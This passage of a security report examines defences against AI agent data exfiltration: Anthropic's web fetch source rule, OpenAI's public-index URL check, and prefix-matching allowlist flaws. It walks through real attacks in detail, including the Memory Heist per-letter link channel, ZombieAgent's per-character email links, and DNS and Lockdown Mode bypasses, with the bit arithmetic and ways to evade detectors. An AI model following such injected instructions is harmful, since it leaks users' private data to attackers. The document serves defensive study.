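Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) adds that an attack required a form that accepted file uploads without validating the content type, so not every n8n server was vulnerable. n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, released nine days after Attias reported it in November 2025. The advisory followed in January 2026.

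### Magika, a learned detector

Hand-written file signatures work poorly for text formats and for the many formats built on ZIP. Google's Magika replaces them with a small neural network, which reads 512 bytes from each of the beginning, middle and end of a file and assigns a probability to each of 113 types. Magika takes about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor, while the `file` command takes less than one. Later versions recognise more than 200 types.

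Fratantonio and colleagues collected 26.5 million files from GitHub, a site for sharing program code, and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. They trained the network on 24 million of these and kept 1.2 million for testing, about 10,000 of each type. Their measure combines two numbers. If *S* is the set of real PDFs in the test and *A* is the set that the detector labels as PDFs, then

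- precision = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*A*|, the share of files labelled as PDFs that are PDFs;
- recall = |*A* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|, the share of PDFs that the detector finds.

The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if precision and recall are both high. A sound check has a precision of 1 on any collection of files, and a complete check has a recall of 1.

Magika's average F1 score was 99%. The best existing tool, a variant of `file`, reached 88% on the types it supports. The average hides large differences between formats:

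| Format | `file` | Magika |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | 100% | 100% |
| Word document (.docx) | 99% | 99% |
| Java archive | 64% | 98% |
| ZIP archive | 56% | 99% |
| Web page | 58% | 94% |
| PowerShell script | 1% | 99% |
| Random text characters | 17% | 84% |

A learned detector adds almost nothing for `fetch_paper`, because the older tools already recognise ordinary PDFs nearly perfectly. It would help a tool that accepts Java archives or must keep scripts out of a folder of text files.

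Detection errors matter more when a tool uses the result to refuse files. Fratantonio and colleagues set Magika's confidence threshold for each type so that 99% of the files given that label are labeled correctly. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns "text" or "unknown", and a tool should refuse the file in either case unless it accepts plain text. At exactly 99% precision, a detector that found all 10,000 PDFs in the test would also let through about 100 other files, or one in every 12,000 that are not PDFs. Magika's PDF score rounds to 100%, so it must let through fewer.

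An error rate of one in 12,000 is good for accidental mismatches, but an attacker does not pick files at random. Magika is open source, so an attacker can alter a file and test it privately until the detector mislabels it. The test is also weak evidence about disguised files, because Fratantonio and colleagues excluded every VirusTotal sample that an antivirus program had flagged, reasoning that such files are more likely to conceal their type. The network reads 0.03% of the bytes in a 5-megabyte paper, and it returns a single type, so a polyglot (a file valid in more than one format) gets at most one label.

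Google uses Magika in Gmail and Google Drive to identify hundreds of billions of files a week, partly to decide which scanner should examine an attachment. Magika is safest in a tool when it runs alongside a signature test and a parser, and a file must pass all three checks. Its mistakes then block some legitimate files but never admit one that the other checks would refuse.

### After the request has gone out

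A web tool can apply these checks only to a response, and a response exists only because the tool has already sent a request. For `fetch_paper` the order of events is:

1. The tool looks up the network address of the host and connects to it.
2. It sends the request, including the path and any data in the rest of the web address.
3. The server receives the request and acts on it.
4. The server sends its headers, among them the content type.
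5. The server sends the document.

The tool can read the content-type label after step 4 and close the connection before the document arrives. This saves time and keeps the document from reaching the model, but the server may already have acted on the request. Servers are supposed to treat an ordinary fetch as read-only, yet some sites cancel an order or confirm a subscription when anyone opens a link.

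A tool can check a document's type before downloading it by sending an HTTP HEAD request, which asks for the headers without the document. However, this request sends the same web address to the same server, so it can carry the same stolen data. The result is also unreliable, since the server can report a PDF in response to the HEAD request and then send a web page when the tool requests the document. Before the tool sends any request, the only evidence of the type is the extension in the address, and whoever writes the address controls it. A type check therefore cannot replace the list of allowed hosts.

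Refusal messages can also reveal information. If the tool returns "response is not a PDF" for one address and "could not connect" for another, the difference reveals to the model that a server exists at the first. Repeating this across a company's internal addresses would map its network. Returning the same, vaguer message in both cases would avoid this. If the tool checks the address against a list of allowed hosts first, it never contacts the internal addresses, so the developer can safely use the clearer message.

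A response check controls what material enters the agent. It can keep out login pages, programs and oversized archives, and Anthropic's web fetch tool uses one to accept only text and PDF content. Checks work better for uploads and local files because the tool doesn't have to contact an outside server. The check can then run before any other action, if the developer puts it ahead of the code that stores or opens the file, which Flowise did not do.

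### Rebuilding the file

A tool can extract the content it needs from a suspicious file and write it to a new file, instead of deciding whether the original is safe to keep. Security companies call this content disarm and reconstruction. OPSWAT's *Mastering File Upload Security with OWASP* notes that OWASP has added it to the principles in its upload guidance.

The software decodes an image into pixels, discards the original file and encodes the pixels as a new image. An archive attached to the end of the original is not part of the pixels, so the new image doesn't contain it. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* presents a tool of this kind, ImSan, which cleaned every image-based polyglot in the paper's tests. Image-based polyglots were the most common kind among the samples from real attacks.

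When a tool converts a file, the developer's own code writes every byte of the output, so the sender no longer decides the format. This is stronger evidence of the output's type than any test of the original. The decoder still has to open the hostile file, so the developer needs to sandbox it. Conversion can also remove features. For example, a PDF rebuilt from pictures of its pages has no working links or form fields, and its digital signature no longer applies.

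A research assistant mostly needs a paper's text, so `fetch_paper` can simply return plain text, as `read_pdf` does. Scripts and attachments inside the PDF then never reach the model.

### Genuine files with hostile text

A file of the expected type can still carry a prompt injection. An attacker can write a paper that includes a sentence addressed to AI assistants and save it as a valid PDF. Its label and signature are correct and it parses without errors, so the tool accepts it. SEI describes an older version of the problem, in which a site that permits HTML receives a valid HTML page containing a malicious script.

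Software can remove a script from a page without harming the text, but a prompt injection is itself text and uses the same letters as the rest of the document. SecureLayer7's *grok-faf-mcp*, about a sister program of claude-faf-mcp, lists the places from which injected text could trigger a harmful tool call, including a web page, a project's README file and a `.faf` file. The repaired claude-faf-mcp lets its context tools read `.faf` files.

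Rebuilding a file helps only against text that people cannot see. Ordinary text extraction keeps white letters on a white page, and the model reads them like any others. If the tool instead converts each page to an image and runs character recognition on it, those letters are lost, but an instruction printed visibly in a paper's abstract still reaches the model.

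## Anthropic's web fetch tool and the source of an address

File-type checks let prompt injections through, but Anthropic's web fetch tool has a check that makes it harder to use one to send private data to a stranger's website. The tool checks where an address came from as well as its form and host, and it refuses any address that only the model has written.

Anthropic released its web fetch tool in September 2025. It is a server tool, so developers can change its settings but not its code. To use it, a developer adds `web_fetch` to the list of tools in a request to the Messages API, the interface developers' programs use to reach Claude. When Claude calls the tool, Anthropic's software downloads the page and adds its contents to the conversation. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of the documentation, describes the tool as it stood in November 2026.

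### Error codes

When the tool refuses an address, Claude receives an error code instead of the page and continues its answer. Nine codes cover specific causes, and a tenth, `unavailable`, indicates an internal error.

| Error code | Cause | When the tool has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_tool_input` | The address is malformed or does not use HTTP or HTTPS | Before the request |
| `url_too_long` | The address has more than 250 characters | Before the request |
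| `url_not_in_prior_context` | The address has not appeared in a permitted source | Before the request |
| `url_not_allowed` | A domain filter excludes the address, it is private, the site's robots.txt file closes it to software, or it seems to contain a credential | Mostly before the request |
| `max_uses_exceeded` | Claude has used up the permitted number of fetches | Before the request |
| `too_many_requests` | Requests are arriving too fast | Before the request |
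| `url_not_accessible` | The download failed | After the request |
| `unsupported_content_type` | The response is not text, HTML or PDF | After the request |
| `content_too_large` | A PDF would take the conversation over its page or size limit | After the request |

Anthropic does not publish the order of the checks, so the last column gives the earliest point at which each one could run. As with `fetch_paper`, a refusal based on the content type comes too late to prevent exfiltration.

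The tool can't detect some causes of `url_not_allowed` from the address alone. To obey robots.txt, the file in which a site lists pages that automated programs should leave alone, the tool needs a copy of the file from the site. It can detect a redirect to a forbidden site only from the first site's response. Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the whole agent for the customer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, every address there has had to pass the domain lists of both the organisation and the agent since 20 October 2026, even if the tool reached it through a redirect.

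The length limit restricts how much data one address can carry, but 250 characters is enough for a name, a home address and a card number. The limit also blocks some legitimate pages because their addresses are longer.

### Domain lists

A developer can set either `allowed_domains` or `blocked_domains`, but not both in the same request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, each entry also covers subdomains, so `example.com` includes `docs.example.com`. The tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path, such as `example.com/papers`, never matches. This mistake is easy to make because Anthropic's web search tool does accept paths.

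Such an entry in an allowlist makes the tool refuse every page on the site, which the developer soon notices, but in a denylist it blocks nothing. Whoever writes either list also has to watch for look-alike domain names.

Managed Agents has another list, `allowed_hosts`, which controls network access from the sandbox where an agent runs its code. In this list, `example.com` covers only that exact host, and subdomains need `*.example.com`, a form that `allowed_domains` rejects. Until 7 October 2026, `allowed_hosts` did not apply to web search or web fetch, so an agent whose sandbox could reach only a few hosts could still have Anthropic's machines fetch pages from elsewhere. The list now covers both tools, and Anthropic's service will not start a session if `allowed_domains` contains a host that `allowed_hosts` does not permit. One drawback is that a developer who adds a host to `allowed_hosts`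 for the fetch tool also opens it to the sandbox.

A developer could replace `fetch_paper` with Anthropic's tool and set `allowed_domains` to `papers.example`. But the tool has no setting that limits it to PDFs, so it would still fetch the archive's login page.

### The source rule

Domain lists are optional, but the source rule applies to every fetch. By default the tool accepts an address only if it has already appeared in one of these places:

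- a message from the user;
- the result of a client tool;
- the result of an earlier web search or web fetch.

The web fetch tool rejects an address with the error code `url_not_in_prior_context` if it appears only in Claude's output, the system prompt, or the results of other server tools such as code execution. For Claude to fetch a page named in the system prompt, the address has to appear in a user message too.

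Suppose Claude has a customer's records in its conversation and reads a web page containing a prompt injection. The injected text tells Claude to add the customer's name to the end of `https://evil.example/log?name=` and open the result. The attacker doesn't know the name, so the page contains only the first part of the address. Claude is the first to write the complete address, so the tool finds no earlier copy in the conversation and sends no request.

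The tool would accept the shorter address because it appeared on the page, but that address contains nothing the attacker didn't already know. More generally, suppose a conversation contains *m* different addresses on the attacker's server, all written before the attacker had any of the private data. Claude can pass on information only by choosing which one to fetch, so the fetched address carries at most log₂ *m* bits. If there is only one address, the attacker learns only that Claude visited it.

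The tool applies the rule by comparing the address, as a string, with the earlier text of the conversation. It does not have to determine whether the address is suspicious or whether Claude has followed an injected instruction. OpenAI chose a different test for its agents, which open only addresses already publicly known.

The source rule does not limit which sites the tool can fetch from. If a user pastes the address of a company's payroll page, the tool accepts it unless a domain list or another restriction excludes it.

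Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, pointed out another weakness when Anthropic released the tool. He had first imagined a rule that accepted only addresses from the user's own prompts, but many applications paste emails or documents into the user message, so an attacker's addresses can arrive in text that counts as the user's. Such an address cannot contain data the attacker doesn't already have, but it can lead Claude to a page with more instructions.

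### Tools that repeat the model's text

Client tool results are a more serious gap, because Claude can influence what they contain. Suppose a developer's `run_code` tool runs Python on the developer's machine and returns whatever the program prints. Claude could write a program that prints an address with a customer's name in it, and the fetch tool would by default accept that address because it appeared in a client tool result. A tool that doesn't run code can weaken the rule in the same way if its error messages quote its input.

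Anthropic describes this problem in the documentation and offers a setting for it, `url_sources`, which it added between August and November 2026. The setting has one key for each kind of source:

```json
"url_sources": {
  "user_input": {"type": "all"},
  "client_tool_results": {
    "type": "except",
    "tools": [{"type": "tool_reference", "name": "run_code"}]
  },
  "server_tool_results": {"type": "all"}
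}
```

With these values, addresses in the output of `run_code` no longer count. The `except` filter is a denylist, so if the developer later adds another tool that repeats Claude's text, its results count until someone adds it to the filter. An `only` filter is an allowlist, so it excludes new tools unless the developer names them. The value `none` excludes every client tool, which is safest when those tools don't need to supply links. The request fails if a name in the filter doesn't match a tool in the request, so a misspelt name cannot silently disable a filter.

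All the keys default to `all`, so the setting has no effect unless a developer changes it. Managed Agents has stricter defaults. Since 7 October 2026, it has not counted addresses that appear only in an attached document or in the output of tools such as the command line, the file reader or an MCP tool.

The credential check, also new since August, refuses some addresses that the source rule accepts. The tool refuses an address that seems to contain a password or an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to an online service), unless the same secret appears in the system prompt or in the text of a user message. A secret that appears only in a tool result does not qualify for this exception. For example, if Claude reads a key from a file and then has `run_code` print an address containing it, the source rule accepts the address, but the credential check should refuse it.

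This check looks for text that resembles a credential, so it misses a customer's name or medical diagnosis and might miss an encoded key. Developers sometimes put API keys in the system prompt, and the exception lets those keys through. The check may also refuse a legitimate download link from a cloud storage service if the link contains a temporary access key and came from a tool.

### The Memory Heist

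Ayush Paul found a way to get private data out of Claude's consumer chat app through links on fetched pages. He published it as *The Memory Heist* on 9 July 2026. The app keeps memories of a user's past conversations and can open web pages, so an attacker who influences it may be able to reach both private data and an outside server.

Paul built a website for an invented coffee shop. When Claude opened the site, a page told it to identify its user by finding that person's profile in an alphabetical directory. According to dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, each directory page had 27 links, one for every letter and one for a hyphen. To spell Paul's name, Claude first opened the link ending in `/a`. The next page had links from `/aa` to `/az`, and Claude opened `/ay`. The tool accepted each link because it had appeared on a page that Claude had already fetched. The server logged each choice, and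 the last address contained the whole name.

Willison (2026) reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking it in a browser would not have seen them. dyb adds that Paul had never stated the home city, and that Claude had inferred it from the name of a high-school hackathon. A filter that searched outgoing addresses for the text of stored memories might therefore have missed the city.

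The source rule works if attackers have to write their addresses before they receive any of the data. Paul's site generated each new set of links after receiving the previous letter. When the server produced the link ending in `/ayu`, it had already received `ay`, the start of the name, and Claude's choice of link added only the next letter.

### The arithmetic of the links

A choice among 27 equally likely links carries log₂ 27 bits, or about 4.75. dyb estimates that the name, employer and city came to about 30 characters, which took roughly 30 fetches after the opening page. The most that these choices could carry is

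30 × log₂ 27 ≈ 143 bits.

The true amount was lower than 143 bits because the letters in names are partly predictable. 143 bits is only about 18 bytes, but that is enough to identify a person and their employer.

To get the name from a single choice, a site would need a separate link for every possible name. A ten-character name such as `ayush-paul` is one of 27¹⁰ possible strings, or about 206 trillion. With one choice per character, the site needs only 270 links across ten pages.

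The attacker also chooses how many links each page has. With 729 links, one for every pair of characters, each fetch would carry about 9.5 bits and the attack would need 15 fetches instead of 30.

The `max_uses` setting limits how much data can leak this way by capping the number of fetches in one turn, which is everything Claude does in response to a user's message. With a limit of five, Claude could load the opening page and make four choices, which would reveal four characters if each page had 27 links, or eight if each had 729. But the API has no default limit, and the count restarts with every turn. Anthropic also notes that when a turn spans several requests, the count leaves out fetches that Claude made from code in earlier requests.

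The other checks would have made little difference. Each choice added only one character to the address, so the addresses stayed well under 250 characters. A name and a city do not look like credentials, and the pages were ordinary text or HTML.

dyb calls the links a covert channel, a concept that Lampson described in 1973 for a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. Claude's fetch tool can only read pages, not submit forms. That restriction concerns the kind of request the tool sends, and every request still reveals which address Claude chose.

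### The repair and the API's defaults

Willison reports that Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty because it claimed it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then fixed the chat app so that Claude can no longer open links it finds on fetched pages. Claude can still open an address that the user provides or a web search returns. The fix makes browsing less convenient, because Claude cannot follow links from one page of a manual to the next.

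Web search results are a much weaker channel for this kind of attack. An attacker would have to get the pages into the search index in advance, so they could not create a new set of links in response to Claude's last choice.

Anthropic did not change the API's defaults in the same way. A month after Paul's disclosure, the Japanese edition of the *web fetch tool* documentation still listed earlier fetch results among the permitted sources. The November edition also lists them and gives `all` as the default for `server_tool_results`. The Traditional Chinese edition, *網頁擷取工具*, gives the same default. Managed Agents has also accepted links from fetched pages since the source rule took effect there in October.

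| Where the address appeared | Messages API, by default | Managed Agents | Chat app after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a user message | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Web search result | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Page that Claude fetched earlier | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |
| Claude's own output only | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Going by the documentation, an API agent is still exposed to Paul's technique if it has private data in its conversation, default settings and no domain list. Anthropic may have safeguards that the documentation doesn't mention.

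Anthropic does not explain why the API differs from the chat app. One plausible reason is that developers want agents that can follow links through a site, and many of those agents hold no private data. Developers who don't need this can apply the chat app's repair themselves by making web search the only server tool whose results count:

```json
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": {"type": "none"},
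  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{"type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search"}]
  }
}
```

This version also excludes client tools, which closes the gap that `run_code` opened. It leaves `user_input` at its default, so Claude can still open addresses that the user provides.

dyb proposes a compromise in which an agent follows links only on sites that the user has named in the conversation. That would stop an injected page from leading Claude through a stranger's site, but it would not protect a user who had asked Claude to open the coffee shop's page. A stricter proposal is to send every request through a gateway that removes any part of the address the agent chose. The agent could then no longer browse a site with more than one page.

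dyb also suggests a detector for long runs of requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. It would have caught Paul's site. A more careful attacker could label the links with random numbers, since the server would know which letter each number stood for.

### Willison's view of the design

In September 2025 Willison tested the chat app and found that it refused addresses Claude had put together. He concluded that nobody could use the tool for exfiltration. But the documentation he quoted that day already listed links from fetched pages as a permitted source of addresses, and Paul used this gap ten months later.

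Willison wrote in July 2026 that the design had impressed him, and he described Paul's finding as a hole in it. His still favourable view seems fair. In the common form of the attack, injected text tells the model to add private data to an address and open it. The source rule always blocks this if no other tool repeats the address. Paul needed a purpose-built website and a model that followed the site's instructions through about 30 fetches.

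Willison considered `allowed_domains` a much stronger protection than the source rule, and a list without the coffee shop's domain would have stopped Claude from opening the site. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the English documentation from June 2026, recommended that developers worried about exfiltration use such a list, limit the number of fetches or turn the tool off. It also warned that some risk remained even with the source rule, and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. A domain list prevents exfiltration only if attackers cannot receive data through any site on it, and Willison noted that it is hard to tell which sites they could use.

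## OpenAI's rule that agents open only publicly known addresses

Unlike Anthropic's tool, which checks an address against the conversation, OpenAI's agents check it against the public web. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) states that an agent may load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded that exact address. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and indexes what it finds, as search engines do.

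### How the check works

The crawler scans public pages and has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. When an agent is about to open a page or load an image, OpenAI's software looks up the complete address in the crawler's index. If it finds an exact match, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise the software either has the agent try a different website or shows the user a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning displays the address and lets the user copy or open it.

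| Address | What happens |
|---|---|
| `https://papers.example/1234.pdf`, which the crawler has recorded | The agent loads it |
| `https://papers.example/1234.pdf?name=ayush` | The agent looks elsewhere, or the user sees a warning |
| A private link to a shared document | The agent looks elsewhere, or the user sees a warning |
| A page on an attacker's site that the crawler has recorded | The agent loads it |

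Suppose injected text tells an agent to add a customer's name to an attacker's web address. The crawler has no access to the conversation, so the resulting address is in the index only if someone published it independently. An address in the index therefore cannot have been built from the user's data, and opening it reveals nothing about the conversation except which address the agent chose.

OpenAI says only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. Some public addresses contain such data, for example when someone mistakenly posts a confidential sharing link on a forum. But opening that link exposes nothing in the address that wasn't already public.

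The match has to be exact, because if the software accepted any address that began with a recorded one, an agent could add private data to the end.

### The checks that came before

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through image addresses. He recounts the history in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December 2023 but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found several ways around it. One of them, described in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, sent a user's past conversations to an outside server.

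OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, a researcher at that security company, got around this restriction in September 2025. He sent an email containing 37 complete addresses, one for each letter, each digit and the space. When the user asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, it read the email and spelled out private data by opening these addresses one after another, so it never had to write its own.

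OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. The rule OpenAI published six weeks later applies the same index test to any address an agent loads automatically.

### The argument about trusted domains

OpenAI considered a simpler rule that would let agents open links only to well-known sites, but it objects that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can send a request through a trusted domain to an untrusted one. The `url_safe` check had this weakness. The security company Tenable (2025) found that the check always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that forward to the actual site, so an attacker whose site appeared in the results could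 hide its address behind an approved one.

A domain check can avoid this by running again after every redirect, as `fetch_paper` does. Redirects do less damage under the index rule because a recorded address contains none of the user's data, so the server that receives the request has none to pass on.

OpenAI also argues that because people visit many sites beyond the most popular ones, a strict list would produce frequent warnings, which users would learn to click through without thinking. The same objection applies to OpenAI's own rule, because an exact match fails for every page the crawler hasn't reached. Those pages could include a new article on a famous news site or the results of an unusual search. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many legitimate addresses the rule refuses, so the claim that the rule causes less friction than a domain list remains untested.

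For some tasks, a short domain list is the stronger protection, as long as outsiders can't receive data through the sites on it. *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on rules for where an agent may send data, calls a destination allowlist sufficient against exfiltration when the user's task names the destination, because private data then cannot reach an attacker, whatever the request contains. When the task names no site, the paper advises against blocking web visits by default, because agents legitimately follow links they discover along the way.

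A domain list suits the research assistant that uses only one archive. An attacker's page may well be in the public index, but it is not on `papers.example`. A general assistant that compares hotels or checks the news cannot work from a list that short. OpenAI also offers a domain allowlist for Codex, its coding agent. The settings screen shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lets developers restrict the kinds of request the agent may send as well.

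### Choosing among public pages

The index includes attackers' pages, so an attacker can still use a code like Babo's, with one page for each character. Rehberger described this trick in 2023. He reports on Embrace The Red that the technical paper accompanying OpenAI's rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, discusses it as a remaining leak. He notes that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits.

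The attacker does have to get every page indexed in advance, as with web search results in Claude's chat app.

If an attacker can observe visits to 27 indexed pages, one for each letter and one for a space, each visit can carry up to about 4.75 bits, as in the Memory Heist. Ten visits can then carry up to 47.5 bits if the agent may open a page more than once, while identifying one person among eight billion takes only about 33 bits.

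If the agent may not open the same page twice, it has 27 choices for its first visit, 26 for the next and 18 for the tenth. The maximum becomes

log₂ (27 × 26 × … × 18) ≈ 44.8 bits.

A ban on repeats therefore reduces the information ten visits can carry by less than 3 bits. But it breaks the simplest code, since an agent with one page per letter can no longer spell "anna". The attacker would need more pages or a more complicated code, which the model might get wrong.

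Radware's attack already included extra pages. Because requests can arrive out of order, Babo added a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. With 27 pages for each of ten positions, 270 in all, the agent never opens a page twice, ten visits again carry 47.5 bits, and the order of arrival no longer matters. Without the extra pages, an attacker who received ten non-repeating visits in scrambled order would learn only which ten of the 27 pages the agent had opened, about 23 bits.

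Rehberger suggests that an attacker could extend the code to thousands of pages. With 1,000 pages, one for each three-digit number, six visits could transmit a 16-digit card number. A ban on repeat visits to a page would hardly affect such a code.

The ban on repeat visits is more useful over a long session, because the leak would otherwise grow with every visit. With 27 pages, the agent can make only 27 visits, and their order carries at most about 93 bits. An attacker who wants more has to get more pages into the index.

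### Caching and Lockdown Mode

OpenAI could save (cache) a copy of each page instead of banning repeat visits. When the agent opened the page again, it would get the copy, and the attacker's server would receive no second request. Embrace The Red proposes both measures and suggests that keeping the copy for a few minutes would probably be enough. Caching interferes less with ordinary work because the agent can reread a page. But an attacker could use the same page again after the copy expired, and the first visit to each page still leaks information. Rehberger had not tested whether ChatGPT already used either measure.

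In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a much stricter option called Lockdown Mode, in which ChatGPT browses only cached pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker with 27 pages in the cache cannot see which ones the agent opens, and the leak through this channel falls from 47.5 bits to zero.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode has considerable drawbacks. Search results may be out of date or missing, according to the help page *Lockdown Mode* (as of December 2026). The setting also turns off agent mode, file downloads and Deep Research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources. OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June. In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) welcomed the design.

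Lockdown Mode is optional, and a user can turn it off for a single chat. It does not change Codex's network access, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents all exfiltration. In organisation-managed workspaces, for instance, connected apps can remain available, and the administrator has to decide which could pass data to an outsider.

### What the index rule does not cover

OpenAI claims only that the rule keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not claim that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to deceive the user.

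Хакер's *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026) describes ChatGPhish, an attack from May 2026 that illustrates the difference. Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso built a web page that made ChatGPT add a false security warning to its summary of the page. The warning linked to a site the attacker controlled. ChatGPT also displayed images from the page, and the user's browser revealed its IP address (its network address) when it loaded them. A browser reveals its IP address to any server it contacts, even if the image's address is public and contains no private data. Ahmeti reported the problem in April, and OpenAI had not fixed it when he published.

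The word "quietly" matters too, because a user can approve an address that fails the check. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url and says it also covers the company's Atlas browser and Deep Research. The software either shows the user the information that would leave the conversation and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. A user may not recognise private data if the attacker has had it encoded. Rehberger also believes ChatGPT treats an address in a user's own message as safe for the rest of the chat, so a pasted email could bring in an attacker's address.

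According to OpenAI, most attacks of this kind fail before they reach Safe Url because the agent's safety training leads it to refuse. But one email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked in half of the tests. The March post does not measure how many of the remaining attacks Safe Url catches.

The check protects only the parts of a product that use it. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about it, and recalls that the older `url_safe` check was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. PromptArmor, a security company, found a similar gap in the website where developers read logs of their applications' conversations with OpenAI's models. The log viewer displayed images insecurely, so data could leak even if a developer had blocked images in the application.

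ChatGPT could also send data to the internet without opening a page. It can run code in a closed container, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point got data out of the container through DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses. A DNS lookup sends the host name to outside servers, so the name can carry data even if nobody fetches a page from that host. OpenAI closed this route on 20 February 2026, three weeks after it published the index rule.

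Check Point later found a way around Lockdown Mode as well. ChatGPT can preview web pages it has written, and a preview could open a pop-up window outside its sandbox, according to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026). In the desktop app, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT used such a window to send the user's messages to an attacker's server without the user clicking anything. OpenAI removed the sandbox permissions that made this possible and informed Check Point on 18 September 2026. Check Point confirmed that the method no longer worked, and its research documents no mass theft of real conversations.

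## Domain and directory allowlists compared as text

A domain allowlist protects an agent only if the code correctly determines whether an address belongs to a listed domain. Three tools with flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026 made the mistake of testing whether the address or path from the model began with a permitted string.

| Tool | Permitted | Also accepted |
|---|---|---|
| WebFetch in Claude Code | `modelcontextprotocol.io` | `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` |
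| Apify's documentation tool | `https://docs.apify.com` | `https://docs.apify.com.evil.com/` |
| MCP filesystem server | `/private/tmp/allow_dir` | `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` |

The end of a host name identifies its owner. Whoever registers `example.com` can create any name that ends in `.example.com`, including `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, without asking the owner of `modelcontextprotocol.io`. A path starts with the outermost folder, so its beginning matters. But a check that compares only the beginning as text also accepts any folder whose longer name starts with the permitted folder's name.

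These checks accepted nearly everything they should, so ordinary users had no reason to notice a fault.

### The three flaws

The WebFetch tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could open pages on a list of trusted domains without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, versions before 1.0.111 checked addresses against the list using `startsWith()`, a JavaScript function that tests how a string begins. An attacker could register a domain, create a subdomain that began with a trusted name, and receive private data in requests the user had never approved.

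Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, which came out at least four months before the flaw became public in February 2026. That version followed 1.0.86, which Anthropic's *Changelog* dates to 22 August 2025, and preceded 2.0.0, which Claude Fast, a site that tracks the releases, dates to 29 September. Users with automatic updates already had the fix when the flaw became public, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026).

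Apify sells ready-made programs for extracting data from websites, and its MCP server makes them available to agents. One of the server's tools, `fetch-apify-docs`, was meant to read documentation from two sites only. Corgea's *Apify Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* reproduces the advisory, which traces the flaw to a check of this form:

```javascript
ALLOWED_DOC_DOMAINS.some((domain) => url.startsWith(domain))
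```

The tool returned the page to the model as text, so the main danger was a prompt injection from a page that looked like documentation. Injected text could, for example, make the model use a particular account token in later calls and run paid jobs on someone else's account. The same server also had a `get-html-skeleton` tool with no domain list. An agent with that tool could still reach the attacker's page, so fixing the documentation tool helped only agents without `get-html-skeleton`.

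Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, found the directory flaw in the MCP filesystem server, a reference program that lists, reads and writes files for an agent. The user names the permitted directories when starting the server. Beber explains in *EscapeRoute* that the server would open a neighbouring directory if its name began with the name of a permitted one. An attacker did not need to find such a directory, because the server would also create one. During the tests, after the server had let it into a directory missing from its list, Claude reported this as a possible security vulnerability.

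Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and the patch came out on 1 July. He also found a related flaw involving symbolic links, CVE-2025-53109, in the same server.

| Flaw | Fixed in | Made public | Severity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24052 (Claude Code) | 1.0.111 | 3 February 2026 | 6.5, 7.1, 7.4 |
| CVE-2026-46341 (Apify) | 0.9.21 | 19 May 2026 | 6.1 |
| CVE-2025-53110 (filesystem server, prefix) | 2025.7.1 | 1 July 2025 | 7.3, 9.6 |
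| CVE-2025-53109 (filesystem server, links) | 2025.7.1 | 1 July 2025 | 7.3, 8.4, 9.6 |

The scores differ because assessors use different versions of the scoring formula and answer its questions differently. For Claude Code, GitHub's score of 7.1 uses the newer version. GitLab's 6.5 and NVD's 7.4, which GCVE (2026) records, both use the older one and differ only on whether the harm reaches beyond the vulnerable program. GCVE's entry also includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had no evidence of exploitation the day after the disclosure.

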